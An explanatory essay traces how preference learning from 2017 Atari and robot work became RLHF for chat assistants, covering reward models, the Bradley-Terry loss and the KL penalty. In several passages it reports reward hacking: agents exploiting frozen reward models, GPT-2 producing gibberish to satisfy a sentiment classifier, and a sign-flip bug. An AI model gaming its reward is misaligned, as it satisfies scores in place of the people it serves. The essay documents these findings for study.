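# From preference learning to chat assistants: what was inherited and what was reinvented, 2017 to 2026

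## The standard story and the four claims inside it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models: neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Their makers first train a network to predict the next piece across an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The best-known method for this later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the narrow sense of the name, people compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model learns to write what the second network scores highly. (Many people use the name more loosely, for any later training that draws on human judgments.)

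Accounts of where RLHF came from usually follow one line of descent. It starts with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind that trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then taught the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries, mainly of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which tries to do whatever a user asks in writing. The line ends with ChatGPT, launched in November 2022. OpenAI (2022)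 said it trained ChatGPT using "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in how it collected the data.

In the standard story, one method was invented in 2017 and researchers scaled it up step by step into ChatGPT and its successors. Shekhar gives the purest version in *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences*, writing that "The recipe never changed". He acknowledges only two differences between 2017 and ChatGPT: text answers replaced game clips, and one reinforcement learning algorithm replaced another. An explainer by sijunhe covers the same four papers in order and ends with a section headed "Putting it together: InstructGPT".

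Official biographies reduce the story to brief credits. Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and is now chief executive of Anthropic, is described on his website as "co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback". The US standards agency NIST (2024) wrote that Christiano "pioneered work on" the method. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's seat on its board in September 2026, it wrote more mildly that he "contributed foundational work".

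The researchers' own accounts vary more. Ouyang and colleagues give the familiar order, with robots and Atari first and summaries afterwards, but add that studies of dialogue, translation and other language tasks influenced the work on text. Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had traced their reward modeling to research on learning to rank, which others had used to order search results, and mentioned agents in simulated environments only as "a related line of research".

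### One question through the recipe

Nearly all the terms needed to judge the standard story come from the InstructGPT recipe. Ouyang and colleagues made up this request to resemble the ones customers typed: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

GPT-3 was a base model, meaning a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given this line, it estimates what would come next on a web page, which might be five ideas, four more writing prompts of the same sort, or a stranger's complaint about the same career. Ouyang and colleagues call the prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different goal from helping the person who typed the line.

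In the first step, a labeler, a person paid to write or judge responses, writes a good answer to the career question, and this answer is called a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model so that the labeler's words become more probable. The model is still predicting text, but it now trains on a small set of demonstrations. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

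For the second step the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the question, between four and nine, and a labeler ranks them. A ranking of four answers contains six preference comparisons (judgments that one output is better than another), and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, $r$. Only differences between scores matter. The model's predicted chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is

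$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so a lead of one point means about 73%, and equal scores mean a coin flip. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labelers' actual choices as well as possible. This step used about 33,000 prompts.

The third step is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number that rates the action (the reward), and changes to earn higher rewards in future. Researchers call the system the policy. Here the policy is the fine-tuned language model, and its action is a complete answer. The model answers the career question, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads the answer during this step, and the 31,000 prompts used for it came with no human labels.

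OpenAI added two restraints. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, here the supervised fine-tuned model. The standard InstructGPT models also kept training on some ordinary text prediction during this step, because without it their scores on public language tests fell.

The three steps used three datasets, so a real customer's question was not necessarily used in all of them. For ChatGPT, OpenAI kept the steps in the same order and had its trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

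### Four claims

The standard story bundles four claims, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

The claim of invention is that the method began in 2017. It depends on whether anyone had already combined human comparisons of behavior, a reward fitted to those comparisons and a policy trained on that reward. Christiano and colleagues themselves name possible precedents, writing that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011, and note that Christiano and colleagues used that older name for their own work. Christiano and colleagues claimed that their key contribution was scaling the approach to deep neural networks and far more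 complex tasks. That claim is a better starting point for defending the standard story than "co-inventor".

Transfer is the claim that this same method then moved to language models. It would be supported if researchers working on text took the essential parts from the 2017 paper and used them for the same purpose. It would be weakened if essential parts came from elsewhere, or if researchers working on text were developing the same method independently. The second possibility is plausible. Ziegler and colleagues cite concurrent work by Böhm and colleagues, who also learned a reward for summaries from human evaluations and then optimized it with reinforcement learning. They also list several earlier experiments with human ratings in translation and dialogue. These citations alone don't show whether the method was transferred, since authors cite similar work as readily as work they built on.

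The next claim is efficacy, that the method made assistants useful and well behaved. Wolfe makes a strong version of this claim in *The Story of RLHF*, calling the alignment of models with users' wishes, primarily through RLHF, "one of the biggest factors in creating the recent generative AI boom". Testing the claim requires comparing results with and without reinforcement learning while keeping the base model and prompts fixed. A large gap would support the claim, but it would be weaker if simpler methods had already produced most of the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers' ratings rose first with a well-chosen prompt, then with supervised fine-tuning, and then with PPO, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement.

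The choice of judges matters too. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose choices trained it, because a good result may only show that the model has learned their habits. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by hiring a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. But they came from the same vendors as the first group, and neither group was made up of the customers who had typed the prompts.

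The last claim, explanation, is that alignment methods work because they learn human preferences. It is the most ambitious of the four and the one people argue for least. Wolfe takes it nearly for granted, saying that people pick out the outputs they like and the model learns to produce more of them. If the claim is right, changing the preferences should change the behavior to match, and a more accurate model of preferences should generally give a better assistant. The claim is weakened if training without preference comparisons, such as imitation of good answers, gives much the same behavior, or if a model satisfies its judges without doing what anyone wanted.

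In 2019, labelers preferred summaries of Reddit posts written by Ziegler and colleagues' model to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The model had learned very well what these workers rewarded under these instructions, but that differed from what the researchers meant by quality. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and they make no claim about "human values" in general.

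### Three senses of continuity

Much of the disagreement about RLHF comes from people using "lineage" in different senses. One sense is continuity of people and institutions, which is strong from 2017 to 2022. OpenAI had a part in all four papers, and Christiano is the only person who is an author of every one. Leike, second author of the 2017 paper, was one of the two team leads for InstructGPT and appears in the acknowledgments of the ChatGPT launch.

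The second sense concerns the formal method, meaning whether the same steps and mathematical objective recur. Author lists can't show this, so one has to compare the procedures. The third sense is causal and concerns whether the same ingredient produced the result each time. Only experiments that remove or replace an ingredient can establish that.

For the formal method, the main features of the four papers compare as follows.

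| Year | Task | Starting model | Supervised stage | Penalty against a reference model | Source of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robots and Atari games | Randomly initialized network | None | None | Contractors; the authors for some tasks |
| 2019 | Continuing text in a style; summaries | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | On books for the style tasks; on reference summaries in one variant | Yes, against the language model before reinforcement learning | Labelers from Scale AI, guided by the authors' examples |
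| 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-3-style models, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters | Yes, on summaries by the posts' own writers | Yes, against the SFT model | Closely trained labelers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge |
| 2022 | Following written instructions of many kinds | GPT-3, 1.3 to 175 billion parameters | Yes, on labelers' demonstrations | Yes, against the SFT model | About 40 screened contractors from Upwork and Scale AI |

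Shekhar's two differences leave out changes to the starting model, the supervised stage and the penalty, though the post later describes the penalty as a fix for models that learn to fool the reward model. Shekhar's timeline also jumps from 2017 to 2020, skipping the year the penalty first appeared in this series of papers.

The step from 2017 to 2019 shows that work can be continuous in one sense but not in another. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both papers, and Ziegler and colleagues say that they follow the 2017 paper in asking people to pick the best of several outputs. In the first sense, this is one continuing research program. But the procedure now began from a pretrained model and included a penalty for drifting from it. Ziegler and colleagues credit that penalty to Jaques and colleagues, who had used reinforcement learning on music and dialogue. The opposite can also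 happen. Akrour and colleagues had already published the basic approach of the 2017 paper, but none of them worked on that paper.

The causal sense is harder to judge from a table, but there is reason to suspect a break here too. Christiano and colleagues started from a random network and removed hints about the task from their environments, so the agent's only guidance was human feedback. GPT-2 could already write passable English before it was trained on human comparisons, and 5,000 of them were enough to change its style. Those comparisons probably selected mostly among things the model could already do, whereas the simulated robot had to learn its backflip from scratch.

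## Preference comparisons and the learned reward

Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn many human comparisons into a reward that a computer could calculate by itself, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice and no one can watch all of it. For example, they trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. There was no obvious formula for rewarding a flip, and a person can hardly demonstrate one with a body like Hopper's. But almost anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip.

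### How the 2017 algorithm worked

At each moment of a game or robot task, the policy chose an action and the reward model scored that moment. Three processes ran at once, without waiting for each other:

1. The policy acted in the simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The computer cut pairs of clips from this behavior and sent them to a person, who chose the left or right clip, called a tie, or answered "can't tell".
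3. Ordinary supervised training adjusted the reward model to fit the comparisons gathered so far.

New behavior therefore kept producing new clips, new clips produced new judgments, and new judgments changed the reward that the policy was pursuing.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors usually answered within three to five. When Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on the robot tasks, they found they would need far more comparisons to get the same result. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. They chose roughly the shortest clips that people could understand without first having to work out what was happening.

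They also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged the results. The models in an ensemble agree where data are plentiful and tend to disagree where data are scarce, so their disagreement can guide which pairs to show people. The system drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the three models disagreed most, which is a form of active learning.

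### The formula and the loss

InstructGPT's rule for turning scores into predicted choices was already in the 2017 paper. It is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analyzing paired comparisons. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the scores of the two clips, each the sum of the scores of its individual moments, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

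Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose the rewards in the first clip add up to 3 and those in the second to 1. Then the formula gives $e^3/(e^3 + e^1)$, or about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. This changes the prediction to $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 0.84.

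Training then minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. A tie sets both to one half, and the researchers discarded pairs marked "can't tell". In the example, choosing the first clip adds 0.17 to the loss, while choosing the second adds 1.85 and pushes the two scores closer together. Because the model allows for random answers, no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss. Without that allowance, a mistaken answer about clips ten points apart would add 10.

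People compare whole clips and don't score individual moments. If they keep preferring clips in which the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, training raises the learned reward for that event because the preferred clips have it in common. The policy can then earn that reward in games that no person sees.

### Robots, Atari and endless rallies

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons answered by a program that consulted the true reward, the agent did slightly better than one trained directly on that reward. The researchers suspected that the learned reward gave more credit for the steps leading up to success.

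Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent improved substantially on most of the seven games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the real score. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, and people rewarded any progress toward overtaking one. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

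The researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, making 900 comparisons in less than an hour. For the Atari experiments, they calculated that each run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Human feedback had become about as cheap as computing, which mattered because the approach's main drawback had been the human time it needed.

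An experiment by Christiano and colleagues later complicated the standard account of how preference learning led to chat assistants. Using simulated labels, they removed parts of the algorithm one at a time, and in one version gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, so the same rally went on forever. As a policy changes, it reaches situations that the early clips didn't cover, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. They concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning".

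### What came before 2017

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged the earlier work they built on. Knox and Stone's TAMER system had already learned a reward function from a person's feedback, though for much simpler tasks. Fürnkranz and colleagues had treated reinforcement learning from preferences as a general problem. The two closest precursors date from 2012.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind. The goal is a behavior of the whole swarm, so an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate what it should do, but can still rank what the robots try. The robot repeatedly demonstrates a behavior, the expert compares it with the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and picks a new behavior to demonstrate. The model scores each run by the share of time the robot spent in various typical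 situations, with a weight for each situation. Training looks for weights that score the preferred run higher by a fixed margin. On two small test problems, a car that must climb a hill and a simulated cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that this earlier work relied on features coded by hand. That is a little unfair to Akrour and colleagues, who proposed to find the typical situations automatically by clustering the robot's sensor and motor readings. But the earlier tasks were smaller in scale, with at most a few moving parts, while the 2017 robots had dozens and the Atari agents had to learn from the screen. Short clips also let the 2017 experiments use about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier ones with less than ten times as much human time.

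The idea of comparing short clips came from *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They observed that an expert may recognize good behavior without being able to demonstrate it. They asked for comparisons between short snippets because these are easier to judge than whole runs, and they looked for questions on which two plausible policies would behave differently. Christiano and colleagues say that they follow this method of asking for comparisons closely. But Wilson and colleagues didn't learn a separate reward. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever snippet is closer to what that policy would do. They also used a computer program as the expert, so they hadn't shown that the method worked with people.

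Christiano and colleagues did not invent the method if "the method" means fitting a reward to comparisons and training a policy on it. Akrour and colleagues had done that five years earlier, with a simpler reward and a more direct search for good policies. Christiano and colleagues' own claim was narrower, about scale, and it holds up well. They used paid workers with no special training, and nobody had taught an agent such complex behavior from human feedback before.

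### From clips to written answers

Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four texts at a time instead of two clips. Reading the opening passage or article takes effort, and a choice among four gets more out of that effort than a choice between two. The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily:

$$P(\text{choose } b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

If one text scores 3 and the other three score 1 each, the chance of choosing the first is about 71%. With two texts, the formula is the same as the one from 2017.

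Labelers were at first asked to rate outputs from 1 to 10. Two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and ratings drifted as labelers got used to the output of a changing model. These problems were a reason to prefer comparisons, as was the finding by Christiano and colleagues that people compare more consistently than they rate.

Stiennon and colleagues went back to pairs in 2020. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to collect comparisons faster. But the pairs within one ranking are far from independent. In a ranking of nine, every answer appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

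| | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a person compares | Two clips of 1 to 2 seconds | Four texts | Two summaries | Four to nine answers |
| Common starting point | Usually none | Same passage or article | Same post | Same prompt |
| What the reward model scores | Each moment, added up over a clip | The whole text | The whole summary | The whole answer |
| Reward model | Three networks trained from scratch | One, built on GPT-2 | One, built on the supervised model | One, built on a fine-tuned GPT-3 |
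| When people label | Throughout training | Throughout training, with one-batch variants | In repeated large batches | Mostly on outputs of supervised models |

Two of these changes brought the method closer to its precursors from 2012. Wilson and colleagues had always compared snippets that began in the same state. Christiano and colleagues dropped this requirement because they couldn't assume that a simulation can return to any chosen moment, and they admitted that different starting points make comparisons harder to interpret. Text avoids this difficulty because a model can answer the same prompt repeatedly. Scoring a complete answer is also closer to how Akrour and colleagues scored complete runs than to adding up scores for each moment of a clip.

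The move from long episodes to single responses changed the learning problem. In Atari, a good move may not bring a reward until much later, and the policy has to learn which of its many actions led to it. Ouyang and colleagues describe their setup as a "bandit environment", in which the model gives one answer and receives one score, and the episode then ends. PPO still treats each token of the answer as a step, but the reward model scores only the finished text.

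Scoring each answer as a whole made the method simpler. It also made the score reflect labelers' judgments more faithfully in one way, because they now saw everything it covered. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what happened in each clip, and had to rely on the algorithm to learn to play the whole game well from those judgments. But when a long answer contains one false sentence, a single score doesn't show where the fault lies. The score also ignores whatever happens after the answer, such as a user acting on bad advice. The 2017 method was at least meant to train behavior whose consequences unfold over time, although each clip showed labelers only a second or two of them.

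### The parts that disappeared

Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement had a mixed record even before preference learning moved to language. It made performance worse on some of the 2017 tasks, and Christiano and colleagues called it "a crude approximation". A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dropped it in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, while still working on games. It did no better than choosing clips at random, and it slowed down updates to the reward model.

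Language models may have given researchers a further reason to leave it out. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They tried several methods of selecting 4,096 comparisons to learn from, and none did significantly better than random choice. Disagreement within the ensemble explained at most 13% of the variation in actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because all of them had started from the same pretrained model. Three copies of one language model probably share more of their mistakes than three networks that start from random weights. The test doesn't rule the idea out, because it covered only summaries and could choose only among pairs that already existed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) returns to the idea with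 a system that attaches many small scoring networks to one frozen language model and uses the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty while it gathers preference data.

Researchers also stopped starting from random weights before they applied the method to text. Ibarz and colleagues first trained their Atari agents to imitate an expert's games, then improved them with comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which reward players only after long exploration, agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress.

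In language tasks, pretraining changed the reward model as well as the policy. The robot reward models of 2017 had only two layers of 64 units, and they learned everything they represented about the task from the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs on GPT-2 because a reward model for text has to understand language. A few thousand comparisons can then teach it which of the qualities it already represents matter to labelers. This helps explain why changing GPT-2's style took no more comparisons than learning a single Atari game.

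### From continuous labeling to batches

At first, Ziegler and colleagues kept the continuous labeling of 2017. They "initially believed online data collection would be crucial", where "online" means that people label the current model's output during training. They retrained the reward model 19 times during each run and paused the reinforcement learning whenever the labelers fell behind.

The results gave the researchers a reason to continue with online data collection, at least for summaries. With the same number of labels, people preferred the online version's summaries about two-thirds of the time over those from a version whose labels were all collected in one initial batch. For continuing stories in a happy or descriptive style, the two versions did equally well. But training runs varied a lot, and the researchers couldn't afford many repetitions with human labelers.

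Online labeling made the work difficult. Labeling, reward training and reinforcement learning depended on one another, so a bug in any of them stopped everything, and the researchers often had to switch the online system off and test one part alone to find it. The labeling company also had to return answers quickly, and by the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model had often already been trained on some of that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues came to think that poor data was limiting their results and that labeling online had made the data worse. They planned to collect a batch of labels, train the reward model, hold it fixed while they trained the policy, and then repeat.

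Stiennon and colleagues carried out this plan. They sent labelers large batches of comparisons and retrained on everything collected so far, which left them time to train the labelers and check their work. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues iterated even less. They note that the steps "can be iterated continuously", but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

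This seems to directly contradict the endless Pong rallies. The most likely explanation is that language models start training much closer to where they finish. A Pong player with random weights has almost nothing in common with a good one, so comparisons of its early play soon become useless. A pretrained model is already fluent, and the penalty for drifting keeps it close to its starting point, so early labels stay relevant for longer. The 2019 results fit this explanation. Fresh labels made no difference for a change of style, but they seemed to help with summaries, where the model had to change more.

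Training against a fixed reward model remained risky. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful Atari runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of nine games, the agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed. People who kept labeling during training could mark down each trick as soon as it became common. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern in text summaries. As they optimized harder against a fixed reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries more and then less, until the model's scores ran opposite to human judgment. These results bore out the 2017 warning, though later researchers found a less demanding way to manage the problem.

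### What survived

The learned reward is the best-preserved part of the original method, together with the Bradley-Terry loss that fits it to human choices. Later versions give one score to the whole text instead of summing over moments, and their formulas omit the allowance for random answers. The reward model still does the same job, which is to score far more output than people label. In 2017 it stood in for a person who saw less than 1% of the agent's behavior. In 2019 it scored two million texts after learning from at most 60,000 labels.

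The mathematical core has the weakest claim to be an invention of 2017. The Bradley-Terry model was already 65 years old, and Stiennon and colleagues could trace their own reward modeling to search engines without going through Atari. The shared formula is therefore poor evidence that the method passed from robots to text. Ziegler and colleagues' use of online labeling is better evidence. They took on this slow, fragile procedure because the 2017 results had given them reason to think it essential, and they gave it up only after trying it. People who had arrived at reward models independently, from search ranking or translation, would have had much less reason to start with online labeling.

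## The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Christiano and colleagues trained their robots and Atari players without a fixed model to stay close to. The three later language papers added a penalty for drifting, which OpenAI took from research on melodies, molecules and chatbots. This penalty changed the goal of the training.

### What the penalty measures

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prompt $x$, let $\rho(y|x)$ be the reference model's probability of writing the response $y$, and let $\pi(y|x)$ be the policy's. Then

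$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The measure of drift is an average over the responses the policy writes. Each response contributes the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the policy than under the starting model. The average is zero if the two models assign every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

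Ziegler and colleagues subtracted this quantity from the reward, one response at a time:

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and the bracket is the same logarithm as before, written as a difference. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain summary, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the summary loses $0.1 \times \log 10$, or about 0.23 points. A response that the policy is less likely to write than the reference model gets a small bonus, but the average penalty over everything the policy writes is never negative.

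A language model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Training programs can therefore apply part of the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement.

### The trust region of 2017

The robot experiments did involve a KL limit, but it applied to each update rather than to the total change from the starting model. Christiano and colleagues trained the robots with an algorithm from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which searches at each update for the best new policy whose average KL divergence from the current policy stays below a threshold. The next update starts from that new policy, so a robot that begins by moving at random can end up doing backflips after many small changes.

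In 2017 the researchers worried that the policy would change too little. They kept the algorithm's standard settings but adjusted the entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices varied, because a policy that has stopped exploring can't adapt to a reward that keeps changing. The Atari agents used a different algorithm. Neither algorithm used a fixed reference.

Language model training usually uses both restraints. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, while the penalty discourages total drift from the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same distinction between the reference, which is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and the "old" policy, which training repeatedly refreshes.

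The history of the trust region fits the standard story fairly well. John Schulman co-wrote the 2015 trust region paper, the PPO paper and the InstructGPT paper, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on the 2015 guarantee that a small enough step won't make the policy worse. The penalty for drifting from a fixed model has a separate history.

### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

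Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, began with a small network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its tunes wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. The researchers took rules from a textbook on composing melodies, such as staying in key and repeating motifs, and turned them into a reward. They knew the rules were incomplete and didn't want reinforcement learning to erase what the network had learned from real songs, so they kept a frozen copy of the network and penalized the new policy for departing from it.

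Excessive repetition almost vanished, and in the two best versions the share of notes in motifs rose from 6% to about 75%. When the researchers trained on the rules alone, without the frozen copy, the resulting policy produced notes that were about as likely as random ones under the original network. Listeners preferred the melodies of all three versions that used the frozen copy to those of the original network. But they didn't hear melodies from the policy trained on rules alone, so the listening test shows that the method as a whole worked, not that the penalty was responsible.

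The same group also generated drug-like molecules, written as strings of letters. The share of valid strings rose from 30% to 36%, but the researchers had to patch the reward by hand after noticing that a model could exploit it by repeating "N" or writing an endless chain of carbon atoms. The molecules were still too simple, and their score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. One reason was that the original network already gave carbon a high probability, and a frozen reference preserves the starting model's faults along with its knowledge.

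*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the mathematics of the penalty to earlier work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 on optimal control, the theory of steering a system to best meet a set objective. Jaques and colleagues described adapting two existing methods. One penalized drift from the previous policy, much as a trust region does, and the other penalized drift from a policy that treats all actions alike. Jaques and colleagues instead penalized drift from a model that had learned from data.

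*Sequence Tutor* used no human comparisons. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques and another set of co-authors did use human feedback, taking the reward from users' implicit reactions to chatbots. They trained the chatbots on past conversations and again penalized departures from a pretrained model. They cited the 2017 preference paper as an example to avoid, arguing that asking people to register their preferences by pressing buttons does not scale.

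Ziegler and colleagues therefore combined two research programs, although researchers in one had criticized the other. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe RLHF for language models in general as "a convergence of two bodies of work": reinforcement learning on language models and learning from human preferences. They credit Jaques's group when they state the penalized objective.

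### GPT-2 with and without the penalty

The 2019 experiment had four tasks. In the two style tasks, GPT-2 continued a short excerpt from a book by 24 tokens. The other two tasks were summarizing news articles and summarizing Reddit posts.

For the style tasks, the researchers set a target for how far the model should drift and let a simple controller adjust $\beta$, raising it when the drift was above the target and lowering it when the drift was below. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Ten nats over 24 tokens means that the policy was, on average, about 1.5 times as likely as the original model to pick each token it wrote, and about 22,000 times as likely to produce the whole continuation. Labelers preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

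Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, like an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Without the penalty, a model trained to score well on a sentiment classifier, itself trained on Amazon reviews, continued three unrelated passages with the same nonsense, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, produced slightly more varied gibberish. Variety alone was therefore not enough, and the policy needed to be kept close to a model of normal English.

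The reverse happened by accident when a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so that the model pursued whatever labelers disliked. This would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because the penalty would become a bonus for drifting. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, which still kept the text fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

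### The policy that training aims for

One can work out exactly which policy earns the highest penalized reward. Start by defining a candidate:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

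$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression for $r$ into the penalized reward and average over the policy's responses. The reference model's probabilities cancel, leaving

$$\text{average } R = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero if the policy equals $\pi^*$ and lowers the total otherwise. So $\pi^*$ maximizes the total.

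Suppose a model has only two responses, A and B. It starts by writing A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the reward is 0 for A and 2 for B. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.9$ and $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$, which add to 1.64. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

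| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average reward | KL from the start, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Best policy, no penalty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 |

With $\beta = 1$, a policy that always wrote B would earn 2 points and lose 2.30 to the drift penalty, so it would score worse than the starting model. The best policy still writes A more than half the time, although the reward model gives B a clearly higher score.

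Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to check their training. For the automatic sentiment reward, they estimated how well the ideal policy would do by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, PPO still scored well below the ideal, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### Training as Bayesian updating

This calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a belief by multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Here, the odds of B against A start at 1 to 9. The reward multiplies them by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which brings them to roughly 0.8 to 1.

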